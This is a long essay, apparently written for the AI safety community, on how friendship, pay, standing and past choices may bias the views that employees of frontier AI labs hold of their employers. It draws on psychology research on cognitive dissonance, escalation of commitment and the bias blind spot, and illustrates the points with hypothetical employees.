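The greater weakness is that cultural capture is hard to prove, as Kwak admits. The officials had plausible economic arguments for their positions, and some of them might have been persuaded by the same arguments from a stranger. Much of the experimental evidence he cites shows that people are more generous and trusting towards members of their own group, or copy people of high status, which isn't the same as adopting a false belief about banking.

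In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) presented an email that he considered a smoking gun. An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, wrote it while the agency was investigating the bank Goldman Sachs. Kwak took the official to be arguing for leniency on the grounds that people who break securities laws are mostly good people who have done one bad thing. A colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives had warned the team not to adopt the thinking of the bankers they were investigating. But Kwak couldn't tell whether the SEC would have won the broader case. Sympathy may have been one reason among several, and private emails from inside a lab would probably be just as hard to interpret.

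### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

Lab staff have faced one large public test of loyalty. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal.

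A reader who knows only the number of signatures might conclude that nearly everyone at OpenAI trusted Altman. But signing is conduct, and employees had several reasons to do it:

- They were about to have a chance to sell shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.
- *Business Insider* later reported that long-serving staff had phoned colleagues late at night to urge them to sign, and that some employees felt pressure to do so.
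- The board had explained very little, and many employees could reasonably have feared that the company would collapse.

The pressure to sign would also have grown as the list did. Someone who refused would have had plenty of company when 400 of 770 people had signed, but after 700 had, only 70 would have been left, and their colleagues could have worked out who they were. The letter would look the same whether all 700 signed from conviction or 400 did and the other 300 followed because everyone else had. The early signatures are therefore better evidence of loyalty than the late ones.

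Comparing employees who had shares to sell with those who had none wouldn't separate the motives either, because people who had worked at OpenAI for years would tend to have more shares, more friends there and more of their lives invested in the company. The letter does show that loyalty, money and fear can together lead nearly everyone at a company to sign, even though the staff can't all have had the same opinion of their chief executive. Outsiders should remember that when they see a long list of employees' names, including a list they agree with.

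### Responsible employees and irresponsible companies

A company could behave recklessly even if loyalty didn't impair any employee's judgment. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a LessWrong post, Kovarik (2025) points out that a company can't lose more than everything it has. If it cared only about money, bankruptcy and the end of the world would be equally bad for it. It would therefore accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid losing a fifth of its market share for certain, even if everyone who worked there would rather lose the market share.

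He suggests several ways the company might get its staff to go along without anybody planning it. One is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and equal numbers of applicants honestly estimate it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, so their average is right. If the company ends up with only those who say 2% or 6%, its staff will put the risk at 4% on average, though none of them has changed their estimate.

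A dissenter who expects the company to replace them may also decide that refusing would lose them their job and prevent nothing, even if a joint refusal would work. Kovarik still favours refusing, because a replacement takes time to find and is probably less skilled. A company could also divide up its information, so that three teams each know one of the three facts needed to recognise a danger.

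Kovarik offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each matters in practice. They still weaken the common inference that a lab will act well under pressure because its employees are thoughtful and decent. Someone who has met a dozen such employees has learned something about them, but rather little about what the lab will do. Employees can make the same mistake, since they see their colleagues' decency every day.

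Gao, the OpenAI researcher who described distortions in the labs' safety research, replied to Kovarik with guesses about his own company. He thought selective hiring was very real, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many who join and care a lot become stressed and leave. He doubted that divided information explained much. He also thought the vast majority of OpenAI's staff didn't see extinction from AI as a serious concern, and that most probably didn't truly think about artificial general intelligence as a serious prospect either.

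When another reader called this insane, Gao answered that it was normal. He said the average Amazon employee doesn't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and that most people see their work as just a job and care about the pay, pleasant colleagues and their families. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and he thought a company growing that fast couldn't keep everyone believing the same things.

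If Gao is right, the theory of identity stakes applies to fewer people than it seems to. Someone who has never believed that their work protects humanity doesn't need to distort evidence to keep believing it. But their good opinion of the company is also weak evidence about the company, because they may have picked it up from colleagues. A survey in which 90% of a lab's staff said they trusted its safety plans would be more informative if it also measured how many had read them.

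Another participant in the discussion thought OpenAI's indifference wasn't natural, because people with strong opinions had worked there and then left. His explanation is again one of selection. Gao was also guessing, and only about one company in 2025. More than a thousand lab employees have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a fair number are willing to publicly state some opinion about where the work leads, though the labs have many more employees than that.

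Another objection to Kovarik is that many employees who do think about the risk want their company to accept it, because they think somebody worse would otherwise take its place. The commenter who made this objection thought the reasoning could be sensible, but worried that so many people at different companies believed it about their own. They can't all work for the best lab, but they could all be right that their lab is better than its replacement, if that replacement would be a careless newcomer. An employee who relies on this argument should be able to name the likely replacement.

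### Standing pulls both ways

Auditors belong to a profession that exists apart from any client, and in Bauer's experiment, thinking about that profession removed the effect of identifying with the client. Safety researchers' profession is less separate from their employers. One forum commenter estimated that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. The commenter gave no method, and the answer depends on who counts as talented. If the estimate is roughly right, safety researchers who want the respect of their profession largely want the respect of lab employees. The same commenter thought the labs' incentives had a large influence on the field's general mood about how hard the problem is.

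The ties extend well beyond the labs' offices. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area would almost certainly have close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests the labs' models, came from frontier labs. Most of the people Transformer interviewed thought their colleagues handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

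Still, criticism can have professional consequences in such a small field. A former OpenAI employee spoke to Transformer anonymously because he was concerned about professional retaliation. He described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research for unflattering implications, and said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. If so, the pressure changed what evidence existed, whether or not it changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers can sincerely say they know of no unflattering results if they have never run the experiments that might produce them.

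Some of the pressure to keep quiet is moral. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued in a forum discussion that colleagues who went on podcasts to call for a halt might lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would make it harder to persuade those managers to adopt safer methods. The researcher preferred to argue internally, and advised the public to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind. The concern about losing influence with managers is a respectable reason for silence, but it also lets employees protect their standing at work while feeling that they are keeping quiet for the sake of safety.

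In the same discussion, a former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there. At one point he hardly minded whether he stayed or left, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. A person in that position has little reason to fear for his salary. This is a single recollection, but it is a better example than most of social pressure, rather than money, affecting what an employee was willing to say.

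Outside the labs, concern for one's standing can have the opposite effect. In one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with the safety community, a participant called for the community to ostracise people who work on making AI more capable, as it would a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry. Others replied that this would be a huge mistake, because less careful people would take the jobs or because it would drive researchers away. Four years later, one of the critics wrote that the original poster had been more right than he had been, but that he now thought safety and capabilities research were too similar for anyone to be sure whom to shun.

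People who break with a lab can also gain standing. Coxon's resignation brought him a newspaper exclusive and public support from former colleagues. Someone with the same doubts who leaves quietly gets neither, and someone who stays and changes a bad decision may never be able to talk about it. Ambitious people could therefore find reasons to think worse of a lab than the evidence justifies, especially if they are leaving anyway.

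Loyalty to colleagues probably influences most lab employees more than the disapproval of the labs' critics does. People who would be most hurt by that disapproval are the least likely to take a lab job in the first place. Those who do take one see their colleagues every day but can stop reading the critics' forum posts whenever they like. Shunning lab employees could deter some people from joining, but it may also strengthen colleagues' influence on those already there. An employee whose outside friends drop them has only colleagues left to talk to and more reason to believe that the critics are unreasonable.

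### Comparing anonymous and signed opinions

A survey could measure how far each audience changes what employees say. Researchers would ask staff to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that their lab makes the world safer. They would tell a third of the participants, chosen at random, that nobody would learn who gave which answer. Another third would expect colleagues to see their answers with their names attached, and the rest would expect the same of readers of a safety forum. The results might look like this:

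| Who would see the answer | Average rating by safety researchers | Average rating by other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 | 70 |
| Colleagues | 65 | 72 |
| Readers of a safety forum | 50 | 69 |

In this made-up case, safety researchers rate the lab 10 points higher in front of colleagues and 5 points lower in front of the forum. If they worried about both audiences equally, their public statements would lean towards the lab. Other staff hardly change their answers, which fits Gao's claim that most of them have little at stake in the question. Existing anonymous interviews can't replace such a survey, because people usually ask journalists for anonymity when they have something critical to say.

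Employees might not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if their employer ran the survey. An old polling technique avoids this problem. Half the participants receive four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half receive the same four plus "my company makes a catastrophe more likely". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of staff agree with the extra one, though no individual has revealed their answer. If only 12% agree when asked by name, the difference suggests that many are keeping quiet. However, even with 1,000 participants, the 30% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the method needs a large lab or several labs together.

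Even a perfectly anonymous survey shows only what people believe now. An employee whose friends talked them out of their doubts two years ago would give the same answer in private as in public. To detect that change, researchers would have to ask people for their private opinions before they joined and again a year or two later. They would also have to ask people who received the same offer but couldn't accept it. A visa lottery would make a good comparison, because chance would decide who joined. If the people who joined came to think much better of the lab and the others didn't, the job must have changed their minds, though the reason could be pay, friendship or better information.

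Transfers between offices could help separate the effect of pay on employees' beliefs from the effect of friendship, because an employee who moves from San Francisco to a small office abroad keeps the same shares but no longer eats lunch with the same colleagues every day.

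## The cost of admitting that past choices were wrong

Someone who leaves a lab can make new friends and find another mission, but they can't change what they did while they worked there. If the work was a mistake, admitting it usually gets harder with each year they stay, and it is still hard after they resign.

### How the cost builds up

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, turns down a government job testing AI models to join a frontier lab in 2020. Over the next two years she persuades two friends to join her, and one of them moves from another country. In 2023 she goes on a podcast to defend the company against a critic who thinks it is speeding up a dangerous race. In 2025 she reads an internal analysis that makes her suspect the critic was right.

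If she had read it in her first month, she would only have had to admit misjudging an employer, but by 2025 she has much more to admit.

| What Ruth did | What she would have to admit | What she could do about it now |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down the government job | She spent five years doing harm when she could have done good | Apply for a similar job, but the five years are gone |
| Recruited two friends | She led people who trusted her into harmful work | Tell them, and risk the friendships |
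| Defended the company in public | She misled listeners, and the critic was right | Retract it, probably to a smaller audience |

Her friends might be angry. But even if they forgave her and everyone forgot the podcast, she would still know what she had done.

Length of service is only a rough guide to how hard it is to admit a past choice was wrong. An engineer who kept servers running for five years and was open about being unsure of the company has less to take back than one who recruited a whole team in six months. Ruth can make the admission easier by separating her decision to join from how it turned out, since joining may have been reasonable given what she knew in 2020. The podcast is harder to defend this way if by then she had heard good objections and ignored them.

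### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their conduct. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to get rid of this discomfort, sometimes by changing a belief. *Cognitive Dissonance*, an overview of the research by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, gives the example of a man who speaks out against animal cruelty while eating a steak. He could stop eating meat or convince himself that "ethical" meat does animals no real harm. Similarly, Ruth could resign or decide that the analysis was flawed.

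The theory includes a rough formula for the amount of dissonance. It starts from the thought that is hardest to change, which is often a fact about the person's own behaviour. If D is the total importance of the thoughts that clash with this fact, and C is the total importance of the thoughts that support it, the amount of dissonance is D / (D + C).

Ruth cannot change the fact that she has worked for the lab. Suppose her reasons for working there, which are her pay, her interesting work and her likeable colleagues, have a combined weight of 6.

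- In her first month, a suspicion that the lab does harm would have had a weight of 2. Her dissonance would have been 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%.
- By 2025, the job she refused adds 2, the friends she recruited add 3 and the podcast adds 2. D is now 9, and her dissonance is 9 / (9 + 6), or 60%.
- If she finds a new reason to be proud of the lab, with a weight of 3, her dissonance falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or 50%.
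- If she dismisses the suspicion, it falls to zero, because her other choices trouble her only if the lab does harm.

Nobody can measure these weights in a real person, but the example shows why the theory predicts that Ruth will reject the new suspicion rather than question her old choices. Giving up that one thought would end her discomfort and let her keep all the others.

### What the experiments found

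In the best-known test, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, all the students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who told no lie, −0.05 among those who lied for $20, and +1.35 among those who lied for $1.

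Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20, worth more than $200 today, to tell someone that dull tasks were enjoyable. They thought $20 was reason enough to lie, so students who received it could go on thinking the tasks were dull, while students who received $1 lacked that reason and came to believe what they had said. If the same happens at AI labs, high pay could protect an employee's judgement. An engineer who can say "I do it for the money" has less need to believe in the company than one who has given all their shares away. However, the experiment had only 20 students in each group, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

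Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they earned. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version with 4,898 students at 39 labs in 19 countries. The experimenters told one group to write arguments for an unpopular policy, which at most labs was a rise in tuition fees. They asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

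| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Average change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Dissonance researchers had long expected people to change their minds more when they freely chose to write something, because they couldn't blame anyone else for it. In this study, free choice had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations, with a range of −0.10 to 0.04. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect in such experiments at 0.81.

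Writing arguments for the policy left students about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, though most of them still opposed it. So Ruth's podcast appearance may have made her think slightly better of the company, and it could have done so even if the press office had ordered it.

The reason for the shift is unclear. Students who argued against their own opinion reported more discomfort and inner conflict, as the theory predicts. But among those who had a free choice, the students who felt the most discomfort ended up favouring the policy least, which is hard to explain if discomfort caused the shift. The students may have found some of their own arguments convincing. If so, an employee's bias would depend more on how often they have made the company's case than on how much they would have to regret. For example, a press officer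 who had recruited nobody could be more biased than an engineer who had recruited five friends but rarely spoke up for the company.

### The dispute over free choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two psychologists who study dissonance, defended the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They pointed out that even the students who were told to write their essays felt moderately free to refuse, so the two groups may have been too similar. They also questioned the choice to replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had worked, and noted that thousands of other experiments support the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) re-analysed the replication's data and found that, among students who argued for the unpopular policy, only those who said they had felt very free changed their attitudes to match their essays.

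The replication's leaders replied to their critics in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that students with strong opinions might both feel less free and change their minds less, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. Nine earlier studies had also reported that people felt even freer in the low-choice group, yet researchers counted all nine as support for the theory.

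Sleegers and colleagues agreed that they hadn't disproved the theory, since they had tested only one method. But they found that the earlier studies using this method typically had 13 or 14 people per group. An experiment needs about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology, and none of the earlier ones had that many. When the Harmon-Joneses and others argued that valid replications need valid methods, a critic replied with a post entitled *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?*

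Some of the critics' explanations would also make the theory less relevant to Ruth. One was that a short, unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are almost always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes, so an effect that fragile would rarely appear in ordinary life.

Arguing for something probably moves people a little towards believing it. It is much less certain that people who freely chose to do so move further because they need to justify themselves. A five-minute essay is also a poor model of five years at a company, which could have a much larger effect or no effect of this kind.

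### The doomsday group that gave up

For decades, the most famous example of a belief surviving disproof came from a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the flood didn't come, members grew more convinced and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before.

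*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that this was largely false. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of its leading members, had published Martin's warnings in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. After the prophecy failed, Martin took it back and the group soon broke up.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Members treated Riecken as an important spiritual figure, and he encouraged this. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he told Laughead he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead, who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, answered, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge," and said he couldn't afford to doubt.

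Laughead gave his speech to comfort a man he revered, so it is poor evidence of what he would have believed if Riecken had left him alone. Still, it sounds like a description of someone trapped by past sacrifices, and Ruth might recognise the feeling.

The Harmon-Joneses replied that the theory never predicted that beliefs would always grow stronger after being disproved, or stay stronger. They cited better-controlled studies, including one from 1975 in which Christians read an article that denied Jesus was the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed stronger faith in his divinity. Dissonance theory doesn't depend on the case of Martin's group, but that case shouldn't be used as proof that committed believers can't change their minds.

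Kelly also thinks scholars overestimate how often religious groups survive a failed prophecy, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. Outsiders who talk only to a lab's longest-serving staff can make the same mistake.

The safety community had also relied on the story. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that the story was a source for Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". Yudkowsky argued that a group can become more extreme after a setback because its moderates leave. A lab can still change in this way when doubters resign, but Martin's group is no longer a good example of it.

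### Investing more after a failure

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. All the students then read five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

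| Who made the first choice | Average given to the chosen division if it had done well | Average if it had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Someone else | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

In Staw's study, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw thought they were trying to prove they had been right. If so, bad news about the lab could lead Ruth to work harder for it, perhaps by taking on a bigger project that might make the past five years worthwhile.

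Later results were mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) gave 365 people similar decisions about marketing and found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons. A meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) found that, on average, people persist more with a failing course of action when they were responsible for starting it.

However, people may give more money to a division they chose because they prefer it, rather than to justify their choice. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) pointed out that people who choose a division usually think it is the better one, while many who inherit the choice would have chosen the other. Suppose everyone who prefers a division gives it $13 million and everyone else gives it $7 million. The people who chose it will give $13 million on average, and those who inherited the choice will give $10 million if they are evenly split.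 The $3 million gap looks like escalation, but nobody is defending a past decision. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues took people's preferences into account, responsibility for the original choice no longer explained much.

Loyalty at a lab is hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth joined because she found the company's plan convincing. If she still finds it convincing after bad news, she may be reluctant to admit that joining was a mistake, or she may be applying the same judgement that led her to join.

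### When the past is a good reason to stay

Past work often changes what a person can achieve next, so it can matter to a decision even though economists usually advise people to ignore time and money they can't get back. Suppose Ruth has spent two years at an AI lab working on a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and it needs six more months. Building something equally useful at a government institute would take her two and a half years. Because her past work has brought the tool so close to completion, she could sensibly finish it and then leave.

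She may also have earned enough trust for managers to listen when she objects to a release, and a new employer might take years to trust her as much. If she promised her team that she would see a project through, keeping her word has value even if she wouldn't make the promise again. Her original decision is also some evidence that she chose well, since she may have had good reasons in 2020 that she has half forgotten. One worrying document needn't outweigh them.

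These reasons to stay are not evidence that the lab makes the world better. Ruth could reasonably conclude that the company does harm and that she should still work there for another six months. Self-justification becomes a danger when she finds that conclusion uncomfortable and treats her good reasons for staying as reasons to think better of the company.

To check, Ruth could imagine that a stranger woke up in her position today, with her skills, her influence and the half-finished tool, but none of her history. If the stranger should stay, perhaps Ruth should too. If Ruth thinks the stranger should leave but that she herself should stay, she ought to be able to explain the difference without mentioning how bad leaving would make her feel about the past.

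### People who left have a choice to defend too

Suppose Ruth resigns at the end of 2025. She now has to defend leaving the lab instead of working there. If the lab turns out to be doing good, she gave up her salary, her influence and perhaps some friends for nothing. She might therefore find bad news about the lab more convincing than she would have before she left.

People who give up a lot to resign, as Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares, probably meant what they said at the time, but they also have more to justify afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which people who had gone to great trouble to join a dull group overlooked its faults, while people who got in easily noticed that it was boring. People who go to great trouble to leave a group might overlook its merits in the same way. A large sacrifice is therefore better evidence for what someone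 believed on the day they resigned than for criticisms they add a year later.

People who leave may also argue for their decision repeatedly, in a resignation letter, in interviews and with friends. Students in the 2024 replication shifted their opinions after a few minutes of one-sided writing, but nobody knows whether the effect grows with repetition.

People who leave a lab can also seem to change their opinion of it more than they really do. In a common type of dissonance experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Chen and Risen (2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's opinion changes, because a choice reveals small preferences that the first ratings missed. Psychologists had for decades taken the pattern as proof that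 people change their opinions to justify their choices.

Suppose Ruth and a colleague both give the lab 50 out of 100 in a rough staff survey, though Ruth's real opinion is 40 and the colleague's is 60. Ruth leaves and the colleague stays. In a more careful survey a year later, Ruth gives the lab 40 and the colleague gives it 60. Neither has changed their mind, but the change in scores makes it look as if leaving turned Ruth against the lab and staying made the colleague fonder of it.

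Ruth also has to explain her five years at the lab. She could justify both those years and her resignation by saying that the company was good when she joined and went wrong shortly before she left. This may be true, since companies change, but it is also the most comfortable thing for her to believe. If people who left in 2021, 2023 and 2025 each say that the decisive change for the worse came in their own last few months, listeners should be suspicious, though people leaving a company in steady decline could also give such accounts.

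A former employee who says that their own work may have done harm from the beginning gives up that comfort. Zarkesh partly did this in his letter to former colleagues. Such an admission deserves extra weight, although it can also win respect from the lab's critics.

### Comparing views from before, during and after

It would help to know what Ruth thought at each stage, in her own words from the time. Her memory isn't enough, because she could honestly forget how much she used to admire the company, or how early her doubts began. Suppose she had recorded how likely she thought it was that the lab made the world safer:

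| When Ruth wrote it | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Before joining, 2020 | 65% |
| After recruiting her friends, 2022 | 80% |
| A month before resigning, 2025 | 40% |
| A year after resigning, 2026 | 15% |

The rise to 80% could be due to self-justification, her colleagues' influence or good things she saw at the lab. The drop to 40% is more informative because, unless she had already decided to leave, she still had every reason to defend the company. The final drop, to 15%, came after she had resigned and had that decision to justify. She may have been right to lower her estimate if the lab broke an important safety promise that year, but if nothing much happened, a listener should probably give more weight to the 40%.

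Someone other than Ruth should make the comparison, because she would be judging whether her own changes of mind were reasonable. Ideally, this person would have no ties to the lab or its critics. They could first read her statements in random order, without dates, and rate the strength of the reasons in each. They could then restore the dates and check what she had learned between statements. Carlsmith's published essays are already a partial baseline of this kind, though few employees have written as much before joining.

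The records would work better if they stayed sealed for a few years, because a published prediction, like Ruth's podcast, is one more thing to take back. Each record should also include the best arguments on both sides and the events that would change her mind, since arguing only one side could shift the opinion she is trying to record.

With records from many people, a researcher could match leavers with colleagues who had given the same estimate a month earlier but stayed. Suppose both groups started at 40%, and after a year of the same public news the leavers were at 20% and the stayers at 55%. The news alone couldn't explain the 35-point gap. The stayers might have learned things inside the company that explain some of it, so the researcher would also ask both groups about events that everyone could see, such as whether the lab had kept a published safety commitment. If they disagreed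 just as much about those, inside information would be a poor explanation, and the researcher should be equally suspicious of both groups' changes.

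## Can a person correct for their own stakes?

Few employees have an impartial outsider who can compare their old opinions with their new ones. They may know that friendship, pride and past choices could be affecting their view of their lab, but they have to decide alone what to do about it. The obvious remedy is to estimate how far these stakes have shifted their opinion and then move it back by that amount.

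### What a correction requires

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke examined this kind of correction in 1994 and were pessimistic about it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne sets out their account in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). To undo an unwanted influence, people must be aware of it, want to correct for it, know how it affects their judgement, and have enough control over their thinking to make the change.

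Suppose Maya, a hypothetical engineer who has spent three years at a frontier lab, wants to know whether the lab makes the world safer.

Maya knows that friendships can bias people, but to correct for this she has to notice that hers are biasing this particular judgement. In research that Ballantyne cites, people accepted that they were biased in general but denied that bias had affected any of their recent judgements. But a parent who umpires a children's baseball game may well notice how hard it is to call their own child out, and Maya might feel the same reluctance about failing a friend's model in a safety test. She probably won't feel anything when she reads a critical article and simply finds it unconvincing.

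**Motivation.** Wanting to be accurate isn't enough. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes an experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put some of them in a good mood. Students thought harder about the product when it was relevant to them, but those in a good mood had more favourable thoughts about it and ended up just as biased. Maya could spend a weekend thinking about her lab and only find more arguments for what she already wanted to believe.

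Maya's affection for her colleagues probably makes her opinion of the lab too favourable. If she also wants the respect of the lab's critics, that desire pushes her opinion the other way. Even if she is sure which way she is biased, she can't learn the size of the bias from any study, because nobody has measured it in lab staff.

**Control.** Maya can write down a lower number, but she can't stop liking her teammates or forget a persuasive conversation. The lower number makes no difference if she keeps planning her career around the old one.

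### How large a correction?

Suppose Maya is 70% confident that her lab does good, which is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. If her stakes have multiplied the odds she would otherwise have given, she can recover those odds by dividing by the same multiplier.

| How much her stakes multiplied the odds | Her confidence after correcting |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 70% |
| 1.2 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 61% |
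| 2 | 54% |
| 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 37% |

If Maya can only say that the multiplier is between 1.2 and 4, her corrected confidence is between 66% and 37%. Even after an honest correction, she doesn't know whether the lab is more likely to do good or harm. If she thinks the two extremes are equally likely, she could average them and get 51%, but that would leave her almost as unsure.

Maya also has to estimate the multiplier herself, and the same stakes give her a reason to guess low. Suppose the true figure is 3, so she would be 44% confident without her stakes. If she guesses 1.5, she will settle on 61%. She may then defend the 61% more stubbornly than she defended the 70%, because she believes she has removed the bias.

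### Correcting too much

Warning people about a bias has unpredictable results. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of the research up to 1994. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

Petty and his colleagues showed how people can overcorrect. Students at Ohio State University first read an interview in which the speaker either praised them or compared them unfavourably with students at the University of Michigan, a rival. They then read a speech by the same person in favour of making final-year students pass a set of general exams. The researchers told some of the students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. The second of the two experiments had 56 students and measured support for the exams on a scale from −16 to +16.

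| Speaker | Average support, no warning | Average support after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 10.57 | 9.29 |
| Dislikable | 7.21 | 11.64 |

After the warning, students found the rude speaker more persuasive than the likable one. Some of these students had been told the exams might start the following year, so they had thought hard about the arguments. In that group, the speaker's likability hardly affected those who got no warning (9.00 against 8.43). Those who were warned corrected for a bias they expected to have but probably didn't. The groups were tiny, so the exact figures mean little, but an earlier experiment with 120 students also found a slight reversal.

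If Maya formed her opinion before she knew anyone at the lab, and her stakes haven't raised her confidence since, dividing her odds by 3 to correct for them would take her from a reasonable 70% to an unreasonable 44%. A conscientious employee could make the same mistake by dismissing a sound safety report because a friend wrote it.

Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat an undefeated Ohio State. Students who took part after the match reported trying much less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.5 among those who took part before it), and the warning had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, perhaps because it seems justified. If so, lab employees may find it easier to correct for affection for their teammates than for contempt for a rival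 company, the attitude that worried Zarkesh.

People can overcorrect when they discard false information. *Overcorrection* describes a study of two job candidates. Both had two positive references, but the second also had a negative one that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred the second candidate, although the valid evidence about both was the same. By the same process, an employee who reads a damaging story about the lab and later learns that it was wrong could end up thinking better of the lab than if nobody had published it.

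### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how bias could have affected them. In another study, people thought a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result was biased, but not their own equally self-serving one.

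According to Ballantyne, this is partly because people judge others by their actions but themselves by what they notice in their own minds. A biased judgement feels the same as an unbiased one, and someone who remembers trying hard to be fair will take the memory as proof that they succeeded. People even insist that their own behaviour is irrelevant to whether they are biased.

Maya would therefore learn more from her past behavior than from introspection. She could check her messages from the past year and count how often she accepted bad news about her own lab at once and how often she looked for an excuse, then do the same for bad news about rivals. A large difference would be harder to explain away than a feeling, though it wouldn't prove bias, since the news about rivals may have been better supported.

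Intelligence doesn't seem to help. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that the bias blind spot was no smaller in people who did better on tests of thinking ability, and was often slightly larger. The Skeptic's Dictionary points out that most other biases are weaker in such people. So clever employees who avoid many common errors may be mistaken in concluding that they avoid this one too. Experts can have the blind spot too. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites studies in which forensic experts saw much less bias in their own work than in other experts' work.

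Ballantyne cites research in which people expected others to be more biased than they really were. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from too much cynicism about others, so it doesn't show how biased anyone is. He also notes that people readily admit to bias about their friends and children, perhaps because a loyal friend or parent is supposed to be partial. If so, employees should find it fairly easy to admit that they are too kind about their teammates, but much harder to admit that they are too kind about their own past five years, because people don't admire partiality toward oneself.

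### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most promising remedy is to consider the opposite. In a 1984 study, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. Telling people to be as fair as possible did little to reduce their bias towards their own side. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

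This is easy to adapt to a lab. When Maya reads that her lab's new safeguard passed its tests, she can imagine the same report with a rival's name on it and see whether she objects to the methods. This helps because she can do it without knowing how biased she is. It is less useful for questions with no single report to examine, such as whether the lab has sped up a dangerous race.

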